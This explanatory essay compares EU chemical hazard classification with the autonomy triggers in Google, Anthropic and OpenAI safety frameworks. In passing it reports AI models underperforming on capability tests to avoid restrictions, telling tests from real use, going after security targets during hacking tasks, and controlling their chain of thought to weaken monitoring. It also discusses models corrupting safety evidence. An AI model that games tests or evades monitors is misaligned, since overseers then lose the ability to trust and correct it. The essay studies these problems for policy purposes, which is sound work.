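# Hazard-based and track-record-based regulation as precedents for AI autonomy triggers

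## What are hazard-based rules, track-record-based rules and AI autonomy triggers?

An AI autonomy trigger is a level of ability at which the developer of an AI model takes on extra safety duties. The ability may be to work for long stretches without human direction, or to do the research that produces better AI models. The duties vary between companies, but common ones are tighter security, closer monitoring and a written case that the model is safe enough to use. One precedent for these triggers is the hazard-based rule, which regulates a substance or an organism because of what it could do, whatever it has done so far. European chemicals law and American controls on dangerous pathogens work this way. Another is the track-record-based rule, which starts strict and relaxes as evidence of safety builds up. Regulators of aircraft and medicines often take this approach.

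The difference between hazard-based and track-record-based rules matters when a model crosses an autonomy trigger and then behaves well. Its developer and outside auditors test its behaviour, thousands of people use it, and nobody catches it deceiving users or sabotaging their work. The extra duties still apply because they depend on what the model can do, which raises the question of whether they should apply despite its good record.

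In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the AI evaluation group METR agreed with the developer Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models were low. METR also thought it plausible that the same models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI research ability. Both findings can be true because risk depends on more than a model's ability.

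### Hazard, exposure and risk

A hazard is something that can cause harm, however likely or unlikely that harm is. *Why a tiger is a hazard, but not necessarily a risk*, a public explainer by Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR), uses the example of a tiger, which is a hazard because it can kill a person. Exposure is contact between people and the hazard, and risk is the likelihood and severity of harm given that contact. Zoo visitors and hikers in a tiger's forest face the same hazard, but the visitors run a far smaller risk, mostly because the tiger is enclosed. When the institute's assessors evaluate a food or a pesticide, they follow the same order. They identify what harm it could do, establish how it does that harm, estimate people's exposure to it, and only then describe the risk.

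Hazard comes in degrees. *The codification of hazard and its impact on the hazard versus risk* (Doe, Boobis and colleagues, 2021) splits it into severity (how bad the effect is) and potency (how little of the substance is needed to cause it). A rule can track those degrees closely, sort hazards into a few bands, or set a single threshold and treat everything past it alike. AI triggers mostly use thresholds or a few bands.

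### Capability and propensity

For AI models, the corresponding distinction is between capabilities, which are what a model can do, and propensities, which are what it tends to do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, say that a model has a capability if it would usually succeed at the task when trying to do it. A model may be able to talk somebody through building a bioweapon but refuse every time. Misalignment is a propensity to pursue aims, or use means, that the model's developers and users do not want.

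A model's capability corresponds well to a chemical's hazard. Doe and colleagues write of a chemical's "capability" to cause harm, and both properties stay the same wherever the chemical or model is used. Exposure corresponds roughly to a model's surroundings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the science for policymakers, names three features of those surroundings that affect the danger of people losing control of a model: how critical the connected systems are, what channels the model can act through, and what it has permission to do. A customer-service chatbot and an agent with its own cloud-computing account may run on the same model but have different exposure.

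The analogy between chemicals and AI models is weaker for propensity, because a model may have something like aims and benzene does not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats capability alone as insufficient for loss of control; the model must also tend to use its abilities against human intentions, or somebody must direct it to. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) groups capabilities and propensities together as "intrinsic" factors, separate from permissions and deployment context. One could use that grouping to argue for leniency. If the hazard is a dangerous ability combined with a bad tendency, then a well-aligned model resembles a chemical that turned out not to be toxic, and its good behaviour is evidence about the hazard itself.

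I think that argument has some force, but it has two gaps.

It leaves out misuse, since a capable model in the wrong hands is dangerous whatever its own tendencies. A model's tendencies are also easier to change than a chemical's toxicity. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) pushed six families of language models towards one end or the other of traits such as risk aversion, then measured how far each had moved. Their estimates from one set of questions predicted behaviour on tasks they had held back, and propensity and capability together predicted it better than either did alone, so a rule that ignores propensity discards useful information. But the follow-up, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), describes shifting a model along a seven-point scale with only a system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives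 it. The traits in the original experiment were much milder than a disposition to sabotage; one was a preference for red over blue.

Unlike a chemical, an AI model can react to being tested. Some models can tell a test from real use, an ability known as evaluation awareness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would bring restrictions. A model cannot easily fake a high score on a hard task, but it could fake a low score, or fake a clean track record by behaving well while somebody watches.

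### Two kinds of rule

A pure hazard-based rule imposes duties based on the harm a thing could do. A regulator classifies the thing, and the duties follow from its classification. Low exposure or twenty years without an incident would not remove them; only new findings about the hazardous property could. A pure track-record-based rule starts with tight limits and loosens them as trials or experience show that the activity is safe, so an operator could be allowed to do much more in its tenth year than in its first.

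Hazard-based and track-record-based rules are not quite the same as risk thresholds, which limit the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of British nuclear plants, where a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Such an estimate can draw on a long record of safe operation, but also on engineering analysis of a plant that has never run.

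Most real regimes mix these approaches. *Hazard v. Risk in EU Chemicals Regulation* (2010) describes European law as largely concerned with minimising risk, but with hazard classifications that restrict products regardless of the risk they actually pose, a feature critics have long disputed. The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025), which developers of the most capable general-purpose models can follow to show compliance with the AI Act, also mixes them. It lists capabilities, propensities and the model's access to tools and systems as separate sources of risk. It also lightens some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one whose risks the developer has already found acceptable. Good behaviour alone does not qualify a model for this treatment, because the newer model must also score no higher than the older one on relevant capability benchmarks, except for minor increases that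 add no material risk.

### Why the triggers follow capability

Developers tie duties to a model's capability rather than to observed misalignment, partly because safeguards take time to build. With a sufficiently capable model, the first unmistakable sign of misalignment could itself be the disaster. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes a similar argument about misuse, saying that developers need to know the capability level at which severe risk begins so that they apply protections once they are needed. The other reason is measurement. Koessler and colleagues recommended capability as the main trigger because evaluators can test it more easily than they can estimate risk, and because it is a better proxy for risk than training compute, though still an imperfect one. Misaligned behaviour may be harder to measure because a misaligned model might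 hide it.

Capability-based triggers have drawbacks. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues warned that companies were asking whether a capability could cause large-scale harm but neglecting how likely that harm was, which can make thresholds too restrictive. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) still found company thresholds to be largely qualitative, capability-based or both. For misuse, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes replacing them with estimates of expected harm that combine a model's capability with the conditions of its release. It uses a different approach for automated AI research. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young expect models' tendencies to matter more as fewer dangerous behaviours are beyond models' abilities. If every leading model has passed a capability trigger, the trigger no longer helps distinguish the worrying models from the rest.

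### Starting a duty and easing it

All of this concerns when a duty should begin. Easing, which means reducing or removing a duty after it has been triggered, requires a separate decision. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), thresholds determine which organisations must meet which obligations, and they inevitably favour what regulators can measure. A rough proxy may be good enough for deciding which models need a closer look, but that doesn't mean it should still determine which duties apply afterwards.

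The available evidence changes as well. Before release, a developer has test results and its experience with earlier models. A year later, it also has usage logs, audits and incident reports. It is therefore consistent to hold that capability should start the duty and that behaviour should count towards easing it. Capability could also govern both decisions, but the argument from timing does not support that position, so it would need a separate defence.

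Three kinds of events can be mistaken for easing. A developer that installs the required safeguards and then releases its model has met a duty that still applies. If a retest shows that the model never reached the trigger, the developer has corrected a measurement. Rewriting the trigger changes the rule for every model it covers, regardless of how each model has behaved. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, records an updated threshold for the automation of AI research.

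### Three kinds of evidence that might lift a duty

People who say that a model "has proved safe" may have quite different evidence in mind. The tiger helps to separate the possibilities.

| What the evidence shows | The tiger | An AI model past an autonomy trigger | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dangerous property is absent | A vet finds no teeth or claws | Tests find that the model lacks the dangerous ability, or lacks any tendency to misuse it | Whether the tests could have missed the property |
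| No harm has occurred in use | Ten years without an attack | Months of use without a serious incident | Whether harm had a real chance to occur |
| Safeguards work | Engineers fail to break the fence | Testers fail to get past the monitoring and access limits | Whether the safeguards will hold against a more capable model |

Each kind of evidence supports a different way of easing a rule. Proof that the dangerous property is absent could justify ending the duty altogether, because the reason for the duty is gone. A record without harm lowers the estimate of risk and might justify relaxing a limit gradually. Proof that a safeguard works is a reason to allow wider use while the safeguard stays in place, but not a reason to remove it.

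Clean behavioural evidence, meaning tests, audits and use that have shown no serious misaligned behaviour, belongs partly in each of the first two rows of the table. A test that tempts a model to sabotage its task is a search for the dangerous property, while months of routine coding without an incident are a record of use. That record also depends on the safeguards in force at the time. If a tiger has attacked no visitors in ten years behind a fence, that is weak evidence of how it would behave without one. Similarly, a clean record under close monitoring is weak evidence of how a model would behave without monitoring.

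The *Code of Practice* calls for separate tests of safeguards. Developers must examine whether their safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has got around them, and how likely they are to become less effective, including under deliberate attack.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* makes several separate claims in its argument about misalignment. It claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that experience with earlier models makes severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment unlikely in the current ones. Another claim rests on direct assessment of the current models' alignment. Others concern mitigation. Anthropic rates catastrophic harm from known misalignment as "likely" to be mitigated, but harm from pervasive, undetected misalignment as only "somewhat likely" to be. It is therefore less confident in its safeguards in the case where the behavioural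 evidence would also have been wrong.

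## What do AI developers' frameworks let good behaviour change?

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a framework that ties extra safety duties to what a model can do. None of the three promises to drop those duties once a model has behaved well for some period. How much good behaviour counts depends on the company and the threshold. At one of Google's thresholds, it can fully replace safeguards against misalignment. Anthropic treats it as one part of a larger argument, and OpenAI accepts it as a type of safeguard.

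Each company decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the evidence is good enough, so the exact wording of its framework matters a lot.

### Where good behaviour can replace safeguards

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, has two tiers of threshold. A model reaches a "tracked" level when, without safeguards, it might cause significant harm, and a "critical" level when the harm might be severe. Version 3.1, from April 2026, added the tracked tier. Google DeepMind (2025) earlier described an exploratory approach to misalignment that relied on critical levels for deceptive reasoning.

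The tracked level for misalignment concerns stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it when it can understand its surroundings and get around basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google must then periodically assess the remaining misalignment risk, both from public release and from risky uses inside the company, such as having the model automate AI research or build security infrastructure. If too much risk remains, Google adds safeguards, such as a monitor that reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers or acts.

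Google can accept a model at this level if it finds either that safeguards have reduced the risk enough or that the model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" needed for a material risk of significant harm. The second finding makes safeguards against misalignment unnecessary, because the model probably lacks the propensities they would guard against.

After that finding, Google must still judge that it has adequate security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would want to copy. It must also keep repeating the assessment.

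The critical levels for machine-learning research include no such alternative. A model reaches the first when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the second when it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. Google must then write a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the model is safe enough for a stated use. Before public release or high-risk internal use, Google must also conclude that safeguards have reduced the risk of severe harm to an acceptable level. It recommends the third and fourth of five security levels that the research organisation RAND defined.

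Propensity is one of several factors Google considers at the critical levels, along with how well the safeguards work and how severe related incidents have been. If the data suggest that misalignment is unlikely, Google allows weaker safeguards.

To compare the two rules, let *S* stand for adequate security, *M* for sufficient safeguards against misalignment, and *P* for a finding that the model is very unlikely to have the dangerous propensities.

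- At the tracked level, Google accepts a model if *S* and (*M* or *P*).
- At the critical levels, Google accepts a model if *S* and *M*, and evidence about propensity can only lower the amount of safeguarding that *M* requires.

If Google misjudges a model's propensity, it might therefore have no safeguards in place to catch the mistake at the tracked level, while at the critical level it would have some, though perhaps weaker ones than it needed. Google gives no reason for treating the levels differently. Two likely reasons are that the possible harm is greater at the critical levels and that those levels also cover misuse, which a model's good tendencies cannot rule out.

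The weak point in the tracked-level rule is the phrase "very unlikely". Google sets no test, probability or minimum amount of evidence for it, and the company's own governance bodies decide whether the standard is met. A strict reviewer could demand years of research, while a lenient one could accept good scores on standard alignment tests.

### Good behaviour as one part of an argument

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, has two thresholds that work as autonomy triggers. The first, on misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the systems could, if something directed them towards it, carry out sabotage that permanently and substantially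 raises the odds of a global catastrophe.

This trigger combines capability with exposure, so the same model could fall below it in a setting where it can't access anything sensitive. The trigger doesn't depend on whether the model has ever shown an inclination to sabotage. Anthropic expects it to apply first to systems in heavy use inside AI companies, because those systems could influence how their successors are trained and what evidence people see about their safety.

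The second threshold concerns automated research, though for now Anthropic evaluates only AI research. Models cross it if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. They also cross it if AI progress runs at double its earlier pace, automation plausibly explains much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally grow threefold in a year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the pace would bring two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the pace of progress.

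For each threshold, Anthropic lists what the whole industry should do and, separately, what it plans to do itself. The industry-wide recommendations are much more demanding.

At the first threshold, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" that its systems will not carry out catastrophic sabotage. The argument can start out simple and rest mainly on what the models are unable to do. As that becomes harder to show, Anthropic expects it to use some combination of four elements:

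- limits on models' access, along with review of the code they write
- tests showing that models cannot carry out irreversible sabotage, which usually means sabotage that nobody notices
- monitoring or restriction of models inside the company
- evidence that models lack the propensity to deceive, manipulate or sabotage users.

Good behaviour supports the last element. Anthropic does not say how far strong evidence of good behaviour could make up for weak monitoring or loose access limits, so a developer could defend quite different combinations of the three.

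At the automated-research threshold, the recommended argument has to cover more people. The developer should show that outsiders, including teams backed by powerful states, will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. It should show the same for its own staff, up to the chief executive. Finally, it should show that the models have no dangerous goals or are otherwise unlikely to cause catastrophic harm on their own. Evidence of propensity mostly helps with this last part. It may help a little against misuse, since a model that reliably refuses harmful requests is harder to exploit, but a thief with the weights could train the refusals away.

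Anthropic warns that, at this threshold, AI systems might do much of the research behind the risk assessment and might be very good at deception and at obscuring evidence. It therefore recommends very high standards of proof and careful checks for whether AI systems have manipulated the key evidence. This complicates any plan to ease duties because of good behaviour. As models get more capable, developers can rely less on what the models cannot do and need propensity evidence more, but the models also become better able to corrupt that evidence.

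Anthropic's plans for itself are more modest. At the first threshold, it plans to describe its systems' capabilities, propensities, monitoring and overall risk in the risk reports it publishes every three to six months. It expects to meet the industry-wide standard but does not guarantee that it will. At the second threshold, it plans to keep comprehensive logs of critical AI development work and use AI to search them for signs of trouble from both people and models. It also plans to assess its models' alignment systematically, pursue ambitious security research, and get outside review of its risk reports.

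Anthropic explains the gap between plans and recommendations as a collective-action problem. If one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic makes a firmer commitment to delay development if it has, or is about to have, a model past the automated-research threshold and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Good behaviour can help Anthropic meet the commitment but cannot end it.

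The plans also allow some easing of safeguards. Anthropic commits either to keep its safeguards as described in its risk reports or to track and report noteworthy changes. It should also try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. The company could therefore relax its monitoring of a well-behaved model and explain why in its next report. The policy sets no standard for how much good behaviour would justify that.

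### Good behaviour as a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three capability areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" threshold, where a model significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" threshold, where it creates unprecedented ones.

In OpenAI's framework, self-improvement is the area closest to the other two companies' autonomy triggers, but its High threshold requires only security controls. A model reaches that threshold when it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as if each had a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Safeguards against a misaligned model are instead required under the cybersecurity category, before large-scale internal deployment of a model with High cyber ability. OpenAI is concerned that a model able to act alone for long stretches might get past the barriers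 and monitors around it, and so undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk.

The framework also covers long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. If a model has this ability and also reaches High or Critical in any tracked area, OpenAI may require a report on safeguards against misalignment. It lists this as a "potential response" in an area still under research. The outside commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* hedged even its description of the cyber requirement with "probably".

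Appendix C.2 of the framework sets out what OpenAI would accept as protection against a misaligned model. For every plausible known route to severe harm, the company must establish at least one of five claims.

- **Lack of autonomous capability:** tests show that the model cannot carry out the harmful task on its own.
- **Value alignment:** the model avoids harm in unfamiliar settings without instructions to do so. Testers try to provoke harmful or deceptive behaviour, and user reports and monitoring of past deployments show no significant evidence of unexpected failures.
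- **Instruction alignment:** large-scale use or realistic testing shows that the model consistently follows instructions, and those instructions rule out severe harm.
- **Reliable oversight:** testers train a hostile agent, or pretend to be one, and the monitors catch most of what it does.
- **System architecture:** the model lacks the access, permissions or persistence it would need to cause the harm.

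The two alignment claims depend on the model's propensities, and OpenAI explicitly counts a record of past use as evidence for them. Because a single claim can be enough to cover a route to harm, the wording would let OpenAI rely on a strong case for value alignment instead of monitoring. Its formal duties would be unchanged, but in practice it would be doing less because its model had behaved well.

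The oversight claim is more robust because it is tested on an agent that testers have deliberately made hostile. If monitors can catch that agent, they still offer protection when the evidence of good behaviour turns out to be wrong. The value-alignment claim has no such backup. OpenAI calls all of these examples illustrative and acknowledges that many of the techniques need more research. An internal safety group weighs the evidence, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

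Bad behaviour can also make the duties stricter. If a model shows the ability and propensity to undermine its safeguards, OpenAI may require a safeguards case that is robust to such undermining. If a model deliberately underperforms in tests, OpenAI may use a cautious upper estimate of its true ability. Google's framework requires stronger safeguards when the evidence suggests misalignment is more likely.

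### A better-behaved model under closer monitoring

In 2026, OpenAI applied its framework to a much more capable model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra was the first model the company classed as Critical in cybersecurity, and also its best-aligned model so far. In one experiment, researchers gave models very hard hacking tasks and left tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation using more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, Astra drew about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour.

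Even so, OpenAI monitored Astra more closely, extending misalignment monitoring to every external use in which the model operates tools. It also required models of this class to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) puts the computing power used for internal monitoring at roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models. OpenAI describes alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer. It found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what appears in its chain of thought, which makes monitoring less reliable.

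So OpenAI did not use the permissive reading of its appendix. The case is limited evidence of how the company treats good behaviour, though, because Astra was both more capable and better behaved than Sol. A fairer test would be a model with Astra's abilities and a much longer clean record.

OpenAI lifted one temporary restriction. It had paused its largest planned training run after a security incident during testing, partly to gather more evidence of alignment, and restarted the run on 28 August once new safety and security requirements were in place. Evidence of good behaviour was therefore one of the conditions for continuing, but OpenAI kept the monitoring.

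Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework was still the basis for classifying Astra, although OpenAI was already planning to go further. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on legal compliance, commits the company to keep using and developing the Preparedness Framework. In August 2026, OpenAI announced it needed a broader approach. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* explains that by late September, the company wanted structured safety documentation before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning (training by reward) could continue. It was also working on a framework to codify such practices. That would move the duty earlier, before anyone has a record of how the finished model behaves.

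### Why Anthropic changed its triggers

Anthropic has loosened or redefined its autonomy triggers several times. Its stated reasons were about which threats mattered and how to measure them, not about good behaviour by its models.

The first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, treated autonomous replication and adaptation as a trigger for stronger safeguards. This is roughly a model's ability to keep itself running, copy itself and adapt without human help. In October 2024, Anthropic turned the trigger into a checkpoint. If a model reached it, Anthropic would do more testing and prepare safeguards faster, but stronger standards would no longer apply automatically. Anthropic explained that it had chosen the original trigger while still working out what the threats were, and had since concluded that replication ability at that level did not call for the next tier of protections. The same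 revision added a threshold for AI research.

In March 2025, Anthropic split the research threshold into a lower level, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research, and a higher one, the ability to dramatically accelerate AI progress. Two months later, it stopped requiring one tier of security protections to withstand sophisticated insiders. The change was again based on the threat model, because the company thought the relevant harms were more likely to come from users bypassing safeguards, or from sabotage by AI systems, than from employees stealing weights.

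By early 2026, measuring capability had become the main difficulty. In its running record of updates, Anthropic (2026) reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower research threshold, but that confidently ruling out a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult". Because of this doubt, the company published a report on the model's sabotage risk, although it did not think the policy required one.

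Later that month, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. It replaced detailed lists of future safeguards with the strong arguments and separated its own plans from its recommendations to the industry. The current version no longer has a threshold for automating entry-level research, though it acknowledges that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

Two further changes narrowed the remaining threshold or made it more precise. In April, Anthropic clarified that doubled progress meant progress in AI capabilities overall, since some readers had taken it to mean researchers' productivity. In July, it decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools greatly sped up progress but other factors slowed it enough to keep the overall pace constant, because the trend might continue. The company intends the threshold to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement by AI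 and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Some abilities that once brought automatic duties no longer do, which partly supports the suspicion that thresholds move as models approach them. But the company has also added duties, including regular risk reports on all its publicly deployed models. Some of the revisions also correct real mistakes, because a threshold based on the wrong threat creates burdens without making anybody safer. None of these changes is a precedent for easing duties on a model with a good record, because each one rewrote the rule itself.

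### When tests can no longer rule out a capability

A capability trigger works only if the developer can tell whether a model has reached it. In May 2026, METR published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research in any domain, but found the report's evidence inadequate to show this.

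Much of the disagreement concerned an internal survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey had too few respondents, overly coarse questions and poor framing. Its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. A more basic problem was that the argument left out the possibility that AI might substantially speed up research before it could automate all of it.

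METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research. That absence is a kind of track record, but it is evidence about what the model can do rather than what it tends to do.

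In August 2026, Anthropic stated that its main task tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. High scores on a saturated test cannot show whether a model is above or below a more demanding threshold. OpenAI had a similar problem with Astra, which scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training and built a new test from 20 recent flaws.

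Besides writing harder tests, developers can look at real-world results. Google's first critical level and one branch of Anthropic's research threshold already depend on the pace of AI progress. Such measures avoid the limits of artificial tasks, but they may give little warning. Anthropic's version counts expected as well as observed acceleration, which helps only if the forecast is good. METR recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators, which change before progress accelerates.

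Good behaviour also matters more once capability tests saturate. While tests can show that a model is incapable of serious sabotage, its intentions matter little for that risk. When tests can no longer show this, the developer has to rely on safeguards, evidence about the model's propensity for sabotage, or both. The frameworks differ in how far they let evidence about propensity substitute for safeguards.

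| Framework and threshold | What starts the duty | Main duty | What good behaviour can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, tracked level | Stealth and situational awareness that might let a model undermine human control | Periodic risk assessments, with safeguards if needed | Can replace safeguards against misalignment, but not security or repeat assessments |
| Google, critical research levels | Much faster AI progress, or full automation of a research team's work | Safety case, safeguards and stronger security | Can reduce the strength of safeguards, but not replace them |
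| Anthropic, high-stakes misalignment | Heavy reliance, sensitive access and moderate capacity for autonomy and subterfuge | Company plan: disclosure in risk reports. Industry recommendation: strong argument against sabotage | Can form one part of the argument |
| Anthropic, automated research | Replacement of research staff, or doubled AI progress linked to automation | Company plan: logs, alignment assessments, security research and outside review. Industry recommendation: strong arguments about outsiders, staff and models | Mainly supports the argument about models, subject to checks for manipulated evidence |
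| OpenAI, High cybersecurity | Automation of major cyberattacks or of finding and exploiting important flaws | Security and misuse safeguards, plus misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use | Can count as a safeguard against misalignment |
| OpenAI, High self-improvement | Help equal to a mid-career engineer for every researcher | Security controls | No stated effect |

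## How does EU chemicals law classify a hazard, and what can undo the classification?

AI companies decide for themselves whether their models have crossed a threshold. In European chemicals law, public bodies make the equivalent decision and courts can overturn it. The Classification, Labelling and Packaging Regulation of 2008 (CLP) sorts chemicals by the harm they can do, and other laws ban or restrict chemicals based on their classification. For example, France proposed in 2016 that the EU classify titanium dioxide, a white pigment in many paints, medicines and toys, as a carcinogen. The EU adopted a milder version of the proposal, and in 2025 the EU's highest court upheld the annulment of that classification.

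### From test data to a binding list

Companies classify most of their chemicals themselves, but for carcinogens and some other serious hazards, the EU usually sets a single "harmonised" classification that binds every supplier. A national authority or a company submits a proposal with supporting data. The Committee for Risk Assessment, a group of scientists at the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), then gives an opinion, and the European Commission decides whether to add the substance to the legal list. Despite its name, the committee assesses hazard at this stage, not risk.

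*Carcinogens, germ cell mutagens, reproductive toxicants* (2025), a guide to the criteria from the French research centre CNRS, describes three categories of carcinogen:

- **Category 1A** is for known human carcinogens, mostly on the evidence of studies in people.
- **Category 1B** is for presumed human carcinogens, mostly on the evidence of animal experiments.
- **Category 2** is for suspected carcinogens, where the human or animal evidence is not convincing enough for category 1.

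The categories grade the strength of the evidence, not the danger of the substance. A weak carcinogen with excellent human data belongs in category 1A, even though a very potent one with a single suggestive experiment may belong only in category 2.

Animal evidence usually counts as sufficient only if researchers find extra malignant tumours in at least two species, or in at least two independent studies of one species. Assessors then consider other facts, such as whether tumours appeared in several organs, whether the test dose was toxic enough to confound the results, and whether the same mechanism would operate in humans. They may also classify a chemical never tested for carcinogenicity if a chemical with a very similar structure causes tumours and other evidence supports the comparison. CNRS notes that assessors generally need more complete information to lower their concern than to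 raise it.

The French health and safety agency, ANSES, proposed category 1B for titanium dioxide when inhaled. In 2017 the committee chose category 2 instead, and only for inhalation, according to the regulatory news service Chemycal.

The Commission followed the committee's advice in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/217* (2020), which applied from October 2021. The classification covered titanium dioxide only as a powder containing at least 1% particles no more than 10 micrometres across, which are small enough to breathe in. According to a note in the listing, the hazard arose when someone inhaled so much dust that the lungs could no longer clear it properly. Another note required suppliers of fibres or chemically altered particles to check whether those forms belonged in a higher category. The Commission also required warnings on some products outside the classification. Liquid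 paint with enough of the small particles, for instance, had to carry a warning about breathing in the spray.

### What follows from a listing

The most direct consequence of classification is the label. A category 1 carcinogen is labelled with the word "Danger" and a statement that it may cause cancer, and a category 2 carcinogen with "Warning" and a statement that it is suspected of causing cancer. Other laws that refer to the CLP category impose heavier consequences. They apply once a substance is on the list, without anyone first having to show that a particular product is risky.

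Cosmetics law bans carcinogens in all three categories by default, along with substances that damage genes or reproduction. A category 2 substance may stay in cosmetics if a scientific committee finds it safe for that use. For category 1, a manufacturer must also show, among other things, that no suitable alternative exists, and the exemption covers only a particular use with a known exposure.

The EU's pesticide law, *Regulation (EC) No 1107/2009* (2009), has "cut-off criteria" that stop the EU from approving active substances that are category 1 carcinogens, fall into the equivalent category for reproductive harm, or disrupt hormones in harmful ways. Draft technical guidance from the European Commission (2015) quotes the main exception, which applies when human exposure is negligible under realistic conditions of use. The standard example is a pesticide used in a closed system with no human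 contact.

The EU can also approve, for up to five years, a substance that fails these criteria if farmers need it to control a serious danger to plant health and have no other means of doing so. Users must still keep exposure to a minimum. Category 1A carcinogens are not eligible, nor are category 1B carcinogens with no safe threshold.

| Category | Main evidence | In cosmetics | In pesticides |
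|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, known | Human studies | Banned, with exemptions that require safety and the lack of an alternative | No approval unless exposure is negligible |
| 1B, presumed | Animal experiments | Same as 1A | No approval unless exposure is negligible or, for some substances, the need is serious |
| 2, suspected | Weaker human or animal evidence | Banned unless a scientific committee finds the use safe | No automatic bar |

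None of these exemptions changes the classification. A carcinogenic pesticide used in a closed system is still classified as a carcinogen. A manufacturer also can't qualify for an exemption just by pointing out that its product has been on sale for years without trouble.

### What can remove a classification

A harmonised classification has no expiry date. Changing or deleting one requires the same procedure that created it, with a proposal, a committee opinion and a Commission decision. The preamble to a later amendment on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, describes proposals both to add classifications and to delete them. Companies must also come forward if they have new information that might change a classification. Britain kept this duty after leaving the EU, in *Establishing mandatory classification of substances*, a chapter of its own version of the law.

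The committee removes classifications when the data support it. Chemycal describes a German proposal to drop one substance's classifications for skin irritation, eye irritation and harm to aquatic life. The committee agreed, based on data that companies had registered with the EU, but kept a separate classification for effects after a single exposure. It decided each classification separately, using the evidence about the property concerned.

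Excluding accident-free use as evidence makes sense because cancer can appear decades after exposure and is common even among people who never touched the substance. A factory could cause a dozen extra cases without anyone noticing, so a regulator can learn very little from the absence of complaints.

A factory's clean safety record would not help to remove a classification, but a careful study of its workers might. For example, researchers could follow exposed workers for thirty years, measure how much of the substance they breathed in, and compare their cancer rates with those of similar people elsewhere. Such a study is evidence about the substance itself, which the CLP criteria accept. If it found no extra cancers, it would still have to be strong enough to outweigh any positive results in animals.

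### How the courts dealt with titanium dioxide

A court can also undo a classification. After manufacturers and users of the pigment titanium dioxide sued, the EU's General Court annulled its classification in November 2022. The court's press release, *The General Court annuls the Commission Delegated Regulation of 2019* (2022), gives two reasons.

One concerned the main study behind the classification, in which rats developed lung tumours after inhaling titanium dioxide. If a rat's lungs are packed with too much dust, the overload may distort the result, so the committee had to work out how full the lungs had been. The volume that dust occupies is its mass divided by its density:

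$$V = \frac{m}{\rho}$$

The committee used the density of individual particles for ρ. But very small particles of titanium dioxide tend to clump together, and the clumps are less dense because of the gaps inside them. If the clumps were half as dense, for example, the same mass of dust would fill twice as much of the lung. The court found that the committee had left this out, so its conclusion that the overload was acceptable was implausible.

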